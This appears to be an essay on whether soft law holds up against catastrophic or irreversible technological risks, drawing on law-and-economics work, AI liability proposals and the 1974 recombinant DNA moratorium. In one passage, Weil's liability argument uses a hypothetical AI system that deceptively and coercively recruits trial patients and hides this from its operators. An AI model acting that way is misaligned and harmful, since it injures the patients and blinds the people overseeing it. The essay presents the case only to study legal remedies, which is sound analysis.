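# Whether catastrophic and irreversible risks undermine the case for soft law

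## What soft law is and why it is favoured

Soft law is the set of rules that guide conduct but that no court or regulator can directly enforce, such as professional codes, technical standards, guidelines and voluntary pledges. Hard law is the statutes, regulations, licences and treaties that create legal obligations. Governments, companies and scientific societies rely heavily on soft law for new technologies, mainly because the technologies change faster than legislatures and treaty conferences can act. Its defenders say that soft rules are quick to write and easy to change, and that people can correct mistakes in them as they emerge. There is dispute in nuclear safety, biosafety and the governance of the most capable AI models over whether this defence holds when a mistake could be catastrophic or irreversible, or when preventing one depends on a few developers.

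Marchant and Allenby (2017) define soft law as instruments or arrangements that create "substantive expectations that are not directly enforceable", unlike treaties and statutes. Other writers on technology policy have since borrowed this definition. One of Marchant and Allenby's examples is the guidelines that the International Society for Stem Cell Research issues to its field, which restrict some kinds of experiment and attach ethical safeguards to others. A scientist who ignores them breaks no law. An act of Congress that caps emissions of a pollutant, by contrast, is hard law, and an agency or a court can act against a factory that exceeds the cap.

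Soft law can still be enforced indirectly. Universities, funding bodies and journals can refuse to deal with a stem-cell researcher who disregards the guidelines. The International Organization for Standardization's standards for handling nanomaterials are not legally binding, but many international contracts and some insurers require compliance with the organization's standards.

### Binding is one property, effective is another

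*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) replaces the single line between hard and soft law with three scales. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds those under it, so that their behaviour is open to scrutiny under the general rules and procedures of law. Precision is the degree to which the rule states unambiguously what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is the degree to which third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Each can vary independently of the others, as some of the paper's examples show.

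| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US statute capping a pollutant | High | High | High |
| Original European competition rules | High | Low | High |
| 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | High | High | Low |
| 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | High | Low | Low |
| 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security | Low | Moderate | Low |

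Abbott and Snidal use "soft law" more broadly than Marchant and Allenby do. For them, it begins "once legal arrangements are weakened along one or more of the dimensions" (quoted in Shaffer and Pollack 2010, *Hard vs. Soft Law*). The 1963 test ban would count as partly soft by this definition, because it gives third parties almost no authority. The narrower usage causes less confusion. Under it, a treaty without an inspectorate is still hard law, though weakly enforced, and a pledge is soft law however exact its wording.

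None of the three scales measures compliance. Abbott and colleagues left it out on purpose, because a definition that included it would make it impossible to ask whether legal form improves compliance. They point out that a declaration with no legal force can have the same content as a binding treaty. Shaffer and Pollack add the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's distinction between compliance, which means only that behaviour matches the rule, and effectiveness, which means that the rule caused the behaviour. A country that never intended to test a bomb complies perfectly with the test ban, though the treaty has changed nothing there. A voluntary guideline that half the laboratories in a field adopt may have changed a good deal. We therefore learn rather little about whether a rule works from knowing whether it is binding.

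### The case for soft law

Advocates of soft law usually start with the failures of hard law. In the early 2000s the United Nations tried to negotiate a ban on human cloning. Marchant and Allenby report that every country opposed reproductive cloning in principle, but the talks still failed, largely because the delegates could not agree on how to define cloning or enforce the ban. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021), Marchant recalled that some participants in debates on nanotechnology fifteen years earlier had insisted that only hard law would do, yet the United States still had no hard law specific to nanotechnology. The "pacing problem" is the tendency of technology to develop faster than lawmakers can regulate it. If this is right, the realistic choice is often between a soft rule and no rule, and soft law only has to be better than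 nothing.

The positive case has three parts, and each carries an assumption about the kind of harm at stake.

Most accounts of soft law put flexibility first. *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) notes that soft rules can be adopted and revised without going through a government's rulemaking procedure, and can be applied across borders. The socio-legal scholars whom Shaffer and Pollack survey think hard law does worst where it presupposes fixed conditions and the situation calls for constant adjustment. But being able to revise a rule quickly does not guarantee that anyone will. *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance* (Thierer, 2020) gives the Association for Computing Machinery's ethics code as an example of an adaptable code. The association wrote it in the early 1970s, refined it in the early 1990s and updated it in 2018, which is slow for computing.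 Flexibility is useful only if somebody notices that the rule is failing and reaches the people able to change it before the damage is done.

The second argument is that soft law allows experiment. Several bodies can try different rules at once, keep what works and drop the rest. Marchant reported in 2019 that the engineering society IEEE alone was preparing fourteen AI standards, on subjects from algorithmic bias to fail-safe design. He and a colleague, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, later assembled a database of 634 soft-law programmes for AI and checked them against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that they delivered what they promised, according to his essay for the Carnegie Council. This weakens the argument from experiment, because a trial teaches very little if nobody can tell how it turned out. Thierer holds that many, if not most, questions about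 the dangers of a technology can be answered only through trial and error in the real world. Even when the trials are well run, that advice is sensible only if the errors are small enough for people to survive and learn from them.

After-the-fact correction, the third part, means letting an activity go ahead and using incidents, lawsuits or new rules to fix what goes wrong. In Thierer's account, soft law is usually backed by consumer-protection agencies, suits for negligence and defective products, insurers who price risk, rival firms, and a press that can ruin a reputation. Much of soft law's force therefore comes from hard law. Marchant similarly observes that courts may hold a company liable for harm that resulted from neglecting well-established industry principles. All of this assumes that harm can be repaired, which requires that victims can sue, the defendant can pay, and there is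 an earlier state to return to.

Marchant calls soft law a "second best" and says that the "good guys" comply while the "bad guys" do not. He also warns that firms can use a code to make a problem look solved, and that the vague wording of many codes makes compliance hard to measure. He sees a further difficulty with AI because following some AI guidelines would mean giving up profit, and companies follow guidelines most readily when they gain by it, for instance because their products then work with other firms' products.

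### Three ways the case could fail

Catastrophe, irreversibility and concentrated control each undermine a different assumption.

Catastrophic harm is harm so large that no injurer could pay for it and society might recover slowly or never. It undermines the assumption that failures are survivable. It also weakens lawsuits as a deterrent, because a firm cannot lose more than it owns.

Irreversible harm persists after the activity that caused it has stopped, so it undermines the assumption that harm can be repaired, even when the harm is small. Marchant and Allenby describe gene drives, which spread a chosen genetic trait through an entire wild species. Such a trait could persist long after the project had closed, even if its effects were modest. Harm can also be severe but reversible, as when a disaster bankrupts the firm behind it but the damage heals within a generation. Permanent harm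 of any size is a reason to wait, because waiting keeps the choice open until people know more.

Concentrated control, where a few firms, laboratories or states decide whether to take a risk that falls mostly on others, is the least clear-cut of the three challenges. It affects whether errors are visible in time. If only the developers know what their tests have found, outsiders learn that a rule is failing only when the developers choose to tell them, and the developers may have reasons not to. Competition and consumer choice, both on Thierer's list of background pressures, are also weaker in a market with few sellers. But having only a few developers makes both voluntary and binding agreements easier to reach. Abbott and Snidal argue that states tend to settle for soft law when bargaining is difficult, and bargaining is harder with more parties.

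The challenges can arise separately, so a defence of soft law that answers one may not answer the others. Insurance helps with harms that are visible and can be compensated, but not with permanent ones. Disclosure rules let outsiders see what a dominant laboratory is doing, but do not change how large an accident could be. To judge a particular soft rule, one therefore has to know whether the harm could have been corrected afterwards, who had the power to stop the activity, and what made people follow the rule.

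In Shaffer and Pollack's summary of the literature, states tend to choose hard law when the gains from cooperation are great and "the potential for opportunism and its costs are high". They tend to choose soft law when the facts are uncertain and the subject affects their sovereignty. A dangerous new technology can easily fit both descriptions, so general theory does not settle in advance whether hard or soft law suits it better.

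### How much the advocates concede

Thierer is among the most committed defenders of soft law, and he believes people should generally be free to innovate without asking permission. But his book has a section on existential risk headed "When Soft Law Isn't Enough". In it, he largely accepts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that our approach to existential risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error". He writes that we need "some prior restraints on technological innovation" for nuclear and chemical weapons, and for future technologies that might pose similar dangers. His models are hard law, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol on chemical weapons and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. He also sees merit in restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment, but rejects mass surveillance and global controls on information.

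Thierer then tries to keep the exception small. He says that calling Facebook an existential threat weakens the term. He also faults Ban Ki-moon, then secretary-general of the United Nations, for a 2016 speech that discussed AI, 3D printing and synthetic biology alongside weapons of mass destruction as if the dangers were comparable. He doubts that strict global regulators will ever exist, and suspects that the cost and difficulty of building chemical and nuclear weapons may explain their limited spread as well as the treaties do. Codes of conduct keep a role even here, and *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023) still relies on communication and coordination among countries and developers.

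In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, the lawyer Grant Wilson also rejects trial and error but reaches a very different conclusion. He proposes a single binding treaty on bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI that could cover later technologies without a new negotiation. It would include a body of experts, a review mechanism, public access to information, binding rules for scientists, laboratory safeguards and oversight of scientific publications. Its core would be a strong form of the precautionary principle. The 1992 climate convention says only that states should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, whereas Wilson wants uncertainty about a global catastrophe to trigger a duty to act.

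Wilson insists on a treaty with worldwide reach because an accident anywhere could harm everyone, and because researchers can move. Richard Seed, an American physicist who hoped to clone a human being, threatened to go to Mexico or Japan if the United States forbade it. Wilson's case against non-binding versions is weaker. He plausibly says that states are less likely to abide by them, but he infers effectiveness from legal form, a link that Abbott and colleagues wanted to leave open for testing. The negotiations over cloning human beings also count against him, because they produced no treaty even though the countries involved agreed on the aim.

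Not everyone accepts that the gravest risks call for hard law. Marchant lists existential risk from superintelligent AI among the problems that no existing agency has jurisdiction to handle, and expects soft law to fill the gap at least for a time. Tracy Pearl, in the *Dickinson Law Review*, names existential threats among the dangers of AI and proposes an international council that would work through soft law, arguing that governments cannot act quickly or well enough.

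Thierer and Wilson agree that there is an exception but disagree about where it begins. Thierer argues that restraint is most justifiable when harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". The width of the exception depends on how the "or" is read. If any one of those properties is enough, plenty of ordinary technologies fall under it. If a harm must also be highly probable and immediate, the exception excludes almost all the risks that worry Wilson, who defines an existential risk as one of low probability and enormous impact.

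They also differ over who should decide. Thierer puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to slow a technology down. Wilson would give a central role to experts working under a treaty. He cites the lawsuits that tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, near Geneva. The plaintiffs struggled to get any court to consider the danger they alleged, and the scientists who assessed it worked at CERN, which may have biased them. Soft law leaves a similar problem, since the developer who judges a risk acceptable often stands to gain from taking it, and nobody else has the legal authority to overrule that judgement.

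## Why harm that cannot be undone or paid for changes the argument

The usual defence of soft law relies on people correcting mistakes after they happen. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) explain why a decision that nobody can reverse calls for a different calculation. They consider a stretch of wilderness that someone wants to develop. Nobody yet knows how much people will value the land in its natural state, but this will become clearer with time. The owner can wait and still build next year, but cannot restore the wilderness after building, even if it turns out to have been precious. Arrow and Fisher therefore subtract from the benefits of building now both the expected value of the lost wilderness and a further amount for losing the chance to act on what people later learn.

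Claude Henry reached the same result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) and called it the irreversibility effect. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known "option value", or "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older idea of the same name. Even a planner with no aversion to risk, who cares only about average outcomes, should sometimes wait when the future is uncertain, the decision is final and waiting brings information.

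The irreversibility effect is most reliable for all-or-nothing choices and can fail when the choice is how much to build. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people strongly prefer steady consumption to giving some up now for more later.

### Sunstein's two principles

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticised the general advice to take precautions against any uncertain harm. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he defends two narrower principles. Under the first, regulators should be willing to pay for delay, as an investor pays for an option, when a serious harm would be irreversible and knowledge is likely to improve. This principle turns Arrow and Fisher's argument into a rule for governments. Under the second, regulators should take special measures against a catastrophic worst case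 even if they cannot reliably estimate its probability. This principle would apply even if nobody expected to learn anything by waiting.

The catastrophic-harm principle needs some limit, because one can imagine a disaster arising from almost any activity. Its most extreme form is the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule can choose badly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example in which one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, even if the second has only a one in a hundred chance of yielding 5. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, would use the rule only under four conditions: nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence, the decision-makers care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options have unacceptable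 outcomes, and the threats are realistic. A technology that might cure diseases or make a country much richer will often fail the second condition, because people care a great deal about such gains.

Sunstein also warns that precaution can itself cause irreversible losses. Money spent on equipment to cut emissions cannot be recovered if the climate turns out to be less sensitive than feared, and a patient who dies while regulators study a drug does not benefit from its later approval. In a trivial sense every loss is irreversible, because time passes. Applying the principle therefore means comparing which of the possible mistakes would be harder to repair, rather than simply favouring inaction.

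People who agree on the facts may still disagree about which choice is more cautious. The encyclopedia describes a dying lake that a chemical might save. Scientists disagree about whether the chemical would rescue the lake, make no difference because the lake will recover anyway, or fail. It would certainly do some harm to animals that drink there. If losing the lake counts as −12 and harming the animals as −5, maximin favours leaving the lake alone, since treating it could produce both losses. A rule that minimises the largest possible regret favours treating it, because leaving a curable lake to die would be the worst mistake in hindsight.

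### A worked example

Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and has a probability of 0.1 of being dangerous. In the mild case, the danger causes a loss of 30, and the operator can then switch the technology off. Deploying now is worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (10 − 30) = 16. Testing for one period first forgoes that period's benefit, but a perfect test lets the operator abandon a dangerous technology before it does any damage, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Trial and error is the better policy here because deployment reveals the danger and society can bear the loss.

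If the damage of 30 recurs for ten periods because nobody can stop it, deploying now is worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (10 − 300) = −11, while waiting is still worth 9. Option value is clearest in an intermediate case. If the damage lasts five periods, deploying now is worth 4, so a planner who asked only whether the benefits exceeded the costs would deploy and miss the chance of getting 9.

The gains and losses may be different for a firm. Suppose it collects all the income and owes compensation for all the damage, but can lose at most 50.

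| Damage if the technology is dangerous | Deploy now, value to society | Test first, value to society | Deploy now, value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, then stopped | 16 | 9 | 16 |
| 30 for five periods | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| 30 for ten periods | −11 | 9 | 14 |

Testing first is also worth 9 to the firm, so it deploys in every row. Damage beyond 50 does not affect its decision. Waiting is better for society once total damage exceeds 100. The threat of paying damages could persuade a firm to wait only if it had more than 100 to lose.

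Waiting is worth 9 only because the test reveals the danger. If the test reveals nothing and the operator deploys anyway, the ten-period case is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (10 − 300) = −20. That is worse than deploying at once, because the operator has lost a period's income and learned nothing. Abandoning the technology, which is worth 0, would be better. If the test catches a dangerous technology half the time, testing and then deploying unless the test finds danger is worth −5.5. The test has to catch about 69 percent of dangerous technologies before that plan beats abandonment. A pause in which nobody runs informative tests loses income and brings no benefit, unless the operator then abandons the technology.

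### Slow adoption, and the objection that only use reveals harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, put a similar argument into a model of a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, and each year without one makes people more confident that none will come. If disaster strikes, the harm is proportional to the technology's capabilities, and some sectors cannot switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology once its extra output exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the yearly chance of disaster, times the chance of being unable to switch back, times the value that would then be lost.

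One numerical illustration assumes a 20 percent probability of a future disaster. The disaster would arrive after 20 years on average, cause damage of one to five times a sector's output, and leave half of the sectors that use the technology unable to abandon it. Twenty years without a disaster reduce the probability to about 8 percent, and forty years reduce it to about 3 percent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent.

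Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a more promising technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. Faster growth in capability means faster growth in the damage after a disaster. It also makes the distant future count for more, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. This holds when potential damage is large, but the conclusion reverses in sectors where damage would be smaller than the output gained.

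I would not read the 60 years as a forecast, and Acemoglu and Lensman also ask for caution. The figure depends heavily on their 4 percent discount rate. At that rate, a yearly harm that starts at 1 has a present value of about 71 if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and 500 if it grows by 3.8 percent. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology.

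The economist Joshua Gans disputes that last assumption. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) distinguishes "lab learning", which needs no adoption, from learning by doing, in which wider use makes a hidden harm more likely to show. If only use reveals the harm and society can withdraw the technology, early adoption may be right even when it is expected to produce a loss in the first period. Suppose the technology yields 10 per period, has a 0.4 probability of being dangerous, and does 30 of damage per period if it is. Using it for one period loses 2 on average but reveals whether it is dangerous. There is a 0.6 chance that it is safe and yields another 10 in the next period, so the trial is worth 4 overall if the future counts as much as the present.

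Irreversibility weakens this argument but does not remove it. In Gans's model, a planner who was already inclined to adopt becomes more careful when adoption cannot be undone. A planner who was inclined to refuse may still allow a limited release as an experiment, accepting some risk of harm in order to learn. Gans thinks laboratory tests work best for products that behave the same way outside the laboratory, such as drugs and building materials, and less well where the harm depends on how people respond, as with a social media algorithm whose effects appear only once millions use it.

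Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he regards as comparable to the harms of earlier information technologies. His objection is a good one for such harms, but it is weak where the first serious failure could itself be the catastrophe, because society would get the information too late to use it. Regulators therefore have to ask whether a small trial would reveal each danger without the harm spreading beyond the trial.

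### Why liability stops working

Acemoglu and Lensman also compare the best path with the one that firms would choose. Firms adopt the technology too early when they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since the sector where it would harm society most may be one where it harms the firm little. Their example is disinformation, which could be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for a social media platform.

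Liability is the ordinary legal way to make a firm count harm to others. The economist Steven Shavell asked when it is enough. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that decide between suing firms after an accident and regulating them beforehand:

- **Knowledge.** If firms understand the risks of an activity better than a public authority does, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.
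- **Ability to pay.** If the harm could exceed what the firm can pay, liability deters too little, which favours regulation.
- **Chance of a lawsuit.** If a firm could cause harm and never face a claim, regulation again has the advantage.
- **Administrative cost.** Liability often costs less to run, because courts act only when there is harm to argue about, whereas a regulator must supervise everyone.

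For catastrophic technologies these conditions conflict, because the developers know most about the danger but could not pay for the harm. Victims may also struggle to sue. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a person whose bank password a criminal steals with an AI system's help, and who may never learn that AI was involved. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

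A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. For the same reason, an electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, even though it would not build the plant if it had to bear the whole risk. It may also spend too little on the plant's safety.

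In Shavell's model, x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, and L is the loss. The socially optimal level of care minimises x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, an injurer must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. But a risk-neutral injurer with assets y below L can lose only y, so it minimises x + p(x)y instead. It therefore takes too little care, and the shortfall grows as its assets shrink.

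A negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, does somewhat better than strict liability. The firm in the earlier example can lose at most 50 and faces a 0.1 chance of causing 300 of damage. A precaution that costs 4 and halves that chance would reduce expected damage by 15. Under strict liability, it would reduce the firm's expected payment by only 2.5, so the firm would not take it. Under negligence, taking the precaution would free the firm from liability altogether, saving it an expected 5, so the firm would take it.

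Marchant observed that courts can hold a firm's neglect of industry standards against it. Soft law is therefore useful, because a voluntary standard can influence even a firm that could not pay for a catastrophe. But the firm would still skip a precaution costing 6, because it would rather risk its 50. The court also has to know what reasonable care would have been, which is difficult if nobody has yet worked out how to make the technology safe.

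The obvious remedy for firms that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause is to require insurance. Shavell shows that these firms are reluctant to buy it voluntarily, since much of the premium covers losses that would otherwise fall on victims. Compulsory insurance makes them face the expected cost of the activity, but it improves safety only if the insurer can observe their precautions. If the insurer cannot tell how well staff are trained, a company with $200 million in assets and a compulsory $1 billion policy may train them less well than it would have without insurance. Requiring firms to hold large assets instead excludes firms that could easily pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case.

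Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) remark in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that the judgment-proof argument applies best to small firms, whereas governments often regulate large corporations with plenty of money and insurance. They explain regulation instead by the mistakes courts make. A company with a safe reactor design may decline to build if a court might wrongly find it negligent after an accident. A regulator can reduce that fear by approving the design in advance. On this view, regulation exists partly to encourage useful activity, though they stress that regulators also misjudge which designs are safe.

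The criticism is a fair account of ordinary regulation, but it does not show that liability would work for catastrophes, because a firm's wealth has to be compared with the harm it could do. The Japanese utility that owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant was a very large company and still needed state money to compensate victims. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, which is more than any company could pay.

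### Two attempts to repair liability for AI

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks courts can deal with such harms by charging developers for the risk before the harm occurs. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he proposes that an AI developer whose system causes a modest harm should pay punitive damages if the same failure could easily have been catastrophic. He imagines a system that recruits patients for a drug trial by deception and coercion and hides this from its operators. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

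Weil answers the complaint that juries cannot estimate such risks by arguing that regulators must estimate them too, and must do so before anything has gone wrong. A jury at least knows how one system failed. He also argues that liability rewards firms for discovering new safety methods, whereas a regulator can usually require only methods that already exist. Van der Merwe and colleagues, unlike Weil, would choose regulation over liability if forced to pick one. They see liability as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives and to support it afterwards.

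Weil's scheme faces legal obstacles. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. In his example the ratio is 200 to 1. Legislation could change these rules, but a harder problem is that an award of $2 billion deters correctly only if every such deployment leads to a lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect, and at some point it would again be more than the firm can pay.

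Weil accepts that the scheme works poorly if small failures seldom precede large ones, or if the cheapest way to prevent small failures does nothing to prevent large ones. He also mentions the problems of developers in other countries and of harms for which no court could assign responsibility. Suppose one company publishes a model, foreign laboratories learn from it and catch up, and a third company then rushes out a dangerous system. No plausible lawsuit would hold the first company liable. For developers who underestimate the danger, he would add compulsory insurance, with coverage that increases with a model's capabilities. A developer that could not find an insurer or raise enough capital itself could not deploy its model. Weil says this requirement is partly regulation in advance.

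Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for, the other developers should cover the rest, each paying a share based on how risky it is. He takes the idea from American state funds in which insurers pay the policyholders of a failed competitor. American reactor operators also share part of the cost of one another's accidents.

Suppose the worked example had six firms that could each lose 50, so that together they could pay for damage of 300. The firm that deploys an untested technology still cannot lose more than 50, and deploying is still worth 14 to it. But the other five now face a 0.1 chance of having to pay 250, an expected loss of 25, while the deploying firm gains only 5 by skipping the test. The others therefore have a strong reason to make it wait, and could even afford to pay it to do so.

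The scheme therefore works only if competitors can find out in time what a firm is about to do and have some way to stop it. Friedman suggests agreements on safety practices and outside audits, with an exemption from competition law if necessary. Because firms may take more risks when others share the bill, he would limit the problem by making the responsible firm exhaust its own money first. The plan also depends on courts finding firms liable, and I suspect sharing the bill would give every developer an interest in helping a guilty competitor win its case. The industry's combined wealth is also limited, so a large enough catastrophe would make all the firms judgment-proof at once.

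### What changes when a few developers decide

An agreement is easier to reach and to keep when there are only a few developers. Six firms can watch one another, and each would bear a noticeable share of any common loss, so each has a reason to care whether the agreement holds. This makes soft law more promising for frontier AI than for a technology that anyone can use at home.

But a small number of firms may also race. Friedman thinks the first company to market a much more capable system could gain customers, capital and perhaps geopolitical influence. He quotes Elon Musk, head of the AI company xAI, who held back on humanoid robots until he decided that they were coming whether or not he built them, and that he would rather take part than watch. In the worked example, if whoever deploys first keeps the whole market, a firm that tests while its rival deploys earns nothing instead of 9,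 and society faces the danger anyway. This is a weakest-link problem, in which one participant who ignores a rule can undo the protection given by all who follow it. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly expect carelessness to spread, because one company's bad practices weaken the others' incentive to be careful.

Separate promises by each firm do little against this. Firms could do much more with a promise that takes effect only if the others make it too, and that lets each firm check on the rest. That promise would still not cover newcomers or developers abroad. It also might not serve the public, which bears most of the risk but takes no part in the negotiation. For example, six firms could all agree to skip the test, because each values deploying at 14.

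When development is concentrated in a few laboratories, so is knowledge of the technology. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect regulators to lag well behind frontier developers in information and technical skill, and Friedman thinks this gap makes the pacing problem worse. Developers don't fully understand their models either. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Noam Kolt (2024) describes abilities that surprised the people who built the models, and notes that researchers observe only the capabilities they test for. He doubts that the market will correct this, because the laboratories are under pressure to outpace each other and are unlikely to bear the social cost of large harms.

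On Shavell's reasoning, developers' superior knowledge would normally be a reason to leave precautions to them, but their inability to pay for the harm removes much of their incentive to use that knowledge well. One possible remedy is to let developers keep designing the tests while giving someone outside the firm the right to see the results and to object. Regulators would need enough expertise to recognise an alarming result, though they would not have to match the developers on every point.

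### What the argument leaves open

If a harm is irreversible or too large to pay for, somebody has to act before it happens. The firm that could cause it also needs a reason to wait that does not depend on its estimate of its own losses, because that estimate leaves out most of the harm. This supports an obligation that comes from outside the firm, but it is a much weaker argument for any particular legal form.

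Economic theory supports more than one instrument. Acemoglu and Lensman find that taxes set sector by sector could lead firms to adopt a new technology along the best path, if the government knew the likely damage in each sector. If it cannot set a different tax for each sector, they suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until enough time has passed without a disaster. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds that neither liability nor regulation is always better, because regulators lack information and injurers can escape paying, and that using both generally works best.

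People who take catastrophic risk seriously need not favour the hardest form of law. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), the research organisation RAND asked 24 American experts in early 2025 to assess 11 kinds of measure over three rounds. The experts were not very hopeful about any of them. They gave the best ratings to incentives for finding and disclosing risks and to voluntary safety standards. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest. These ratings are opinions about whether the measures are desirable and feasible, and they do not show which would prevent the most harm.

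The worked example suggests why a softer rule could sometimes be enough. The threat of damages afterwards would make the firm wait only if it had more than 100 to lose, and it has 50. But deploying without testing is worth only 5 more to the firm than testing first, so any certain loss greater than 5 for skipping the test would change its decision, and the firm can afford to pay that much. The loss could come from a regulator's fine, a higher insurance premium, the withdrawal of a research grant or the departure of a large customer. Whoever imposes it must be able to tell, before the harm occurs, that the firm skipped the test, and must be willing to act.

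## Scientists' own moratoria on recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked scientists around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a field that several of the eleven had helped create. Fifty years later, 38 scientists asked their colleagues not to build mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Both groups acted before anyone had been harmed, and no law required other scientists to comply. The danger feared in 1974 turned out to be small. Mirror bacteria could be far more dangerous, and there might be no way to remove them once they had spread.

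### The halt of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By 1973 they could put it into the bacterium *E. coli*, which then copied it. Strains of *E. coli* commonly live in the human gut and can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), usually known as the Berg letter, Paul Berg and ten colleagues warned that new genes might spread among people, animals and plants "with unpredictable effects".

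They asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new forms of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. For work with other animal DNA, they asked only for careful thought. They wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to oversee tests of the hazards and draw up guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that some worthwhile experiments would be lost.

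Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It seems to have changed what people did, since the letter mentions several groups that were planning to use the new technique. Time's *DOOMSDAY* compares the halt with an attempt in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. That attempt soon failed because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway.

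The biologists had some advantages over the physicists. Their signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, two inventors of the technique, who were giving up their own experiments. The halt was narrow, and the meeting to review it was only about seven months away, so a laboratory that complied lost little. Under proposals for a joint pause, AI developers would risk more, because a firm that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't.

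The signatories also meant the pause to produce information, since they asked for research into the hazards at the same time as the delay.

### Asilomar and the NIH Guidelines

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists attended, along with some lawyers and journalists. They agreed that most of the work could resume behind suitable barriers, that the barriers should be strictest at the start, and that a few experiments were still too dangerous to do at all. Their containment scheme became the model for NIH's rules, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*.

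NIH issued its Guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment. The lowest, P1, required little more than good laboratory practice, while P4 required the kind of sealed facility used for the deadliest germs. The Guidelines also set levels of biological containment, which relied on weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the stronger the barriers had to be. NIH prohibited some work, including the deliberate release of organisms that contained recombinant DNA.

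The Guidelines bound only recipients of federal money. A university that broke them could lose its grants, so the Guidelines were much firmer than a pledge. But a company that took no federal money could ignore them without breaking any law. American policy on research that makes viruses more dangerous later also relied on control of federal funding.

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 to close the gap. The best known, from Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Paul Rogers, would have extended federal rules to private laboratories. Many biologists lobbied against the bills, arguing that new evidence had made the danger look smaller. None of the bills passed.

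The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did legislate. Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory there, and in the summer of 1976 the city council held heated public hearings and asked for a halt to research at the two highest levels of containment. It appointed a review board of local residents, most of whom had no scientific training. The board spent months questioning experts and concluded that the work could go ahead with some extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that made the NIH Guidelines compulsory for all recombinant DNA research in the city, whoever paid for it, and added the board's safeguards.

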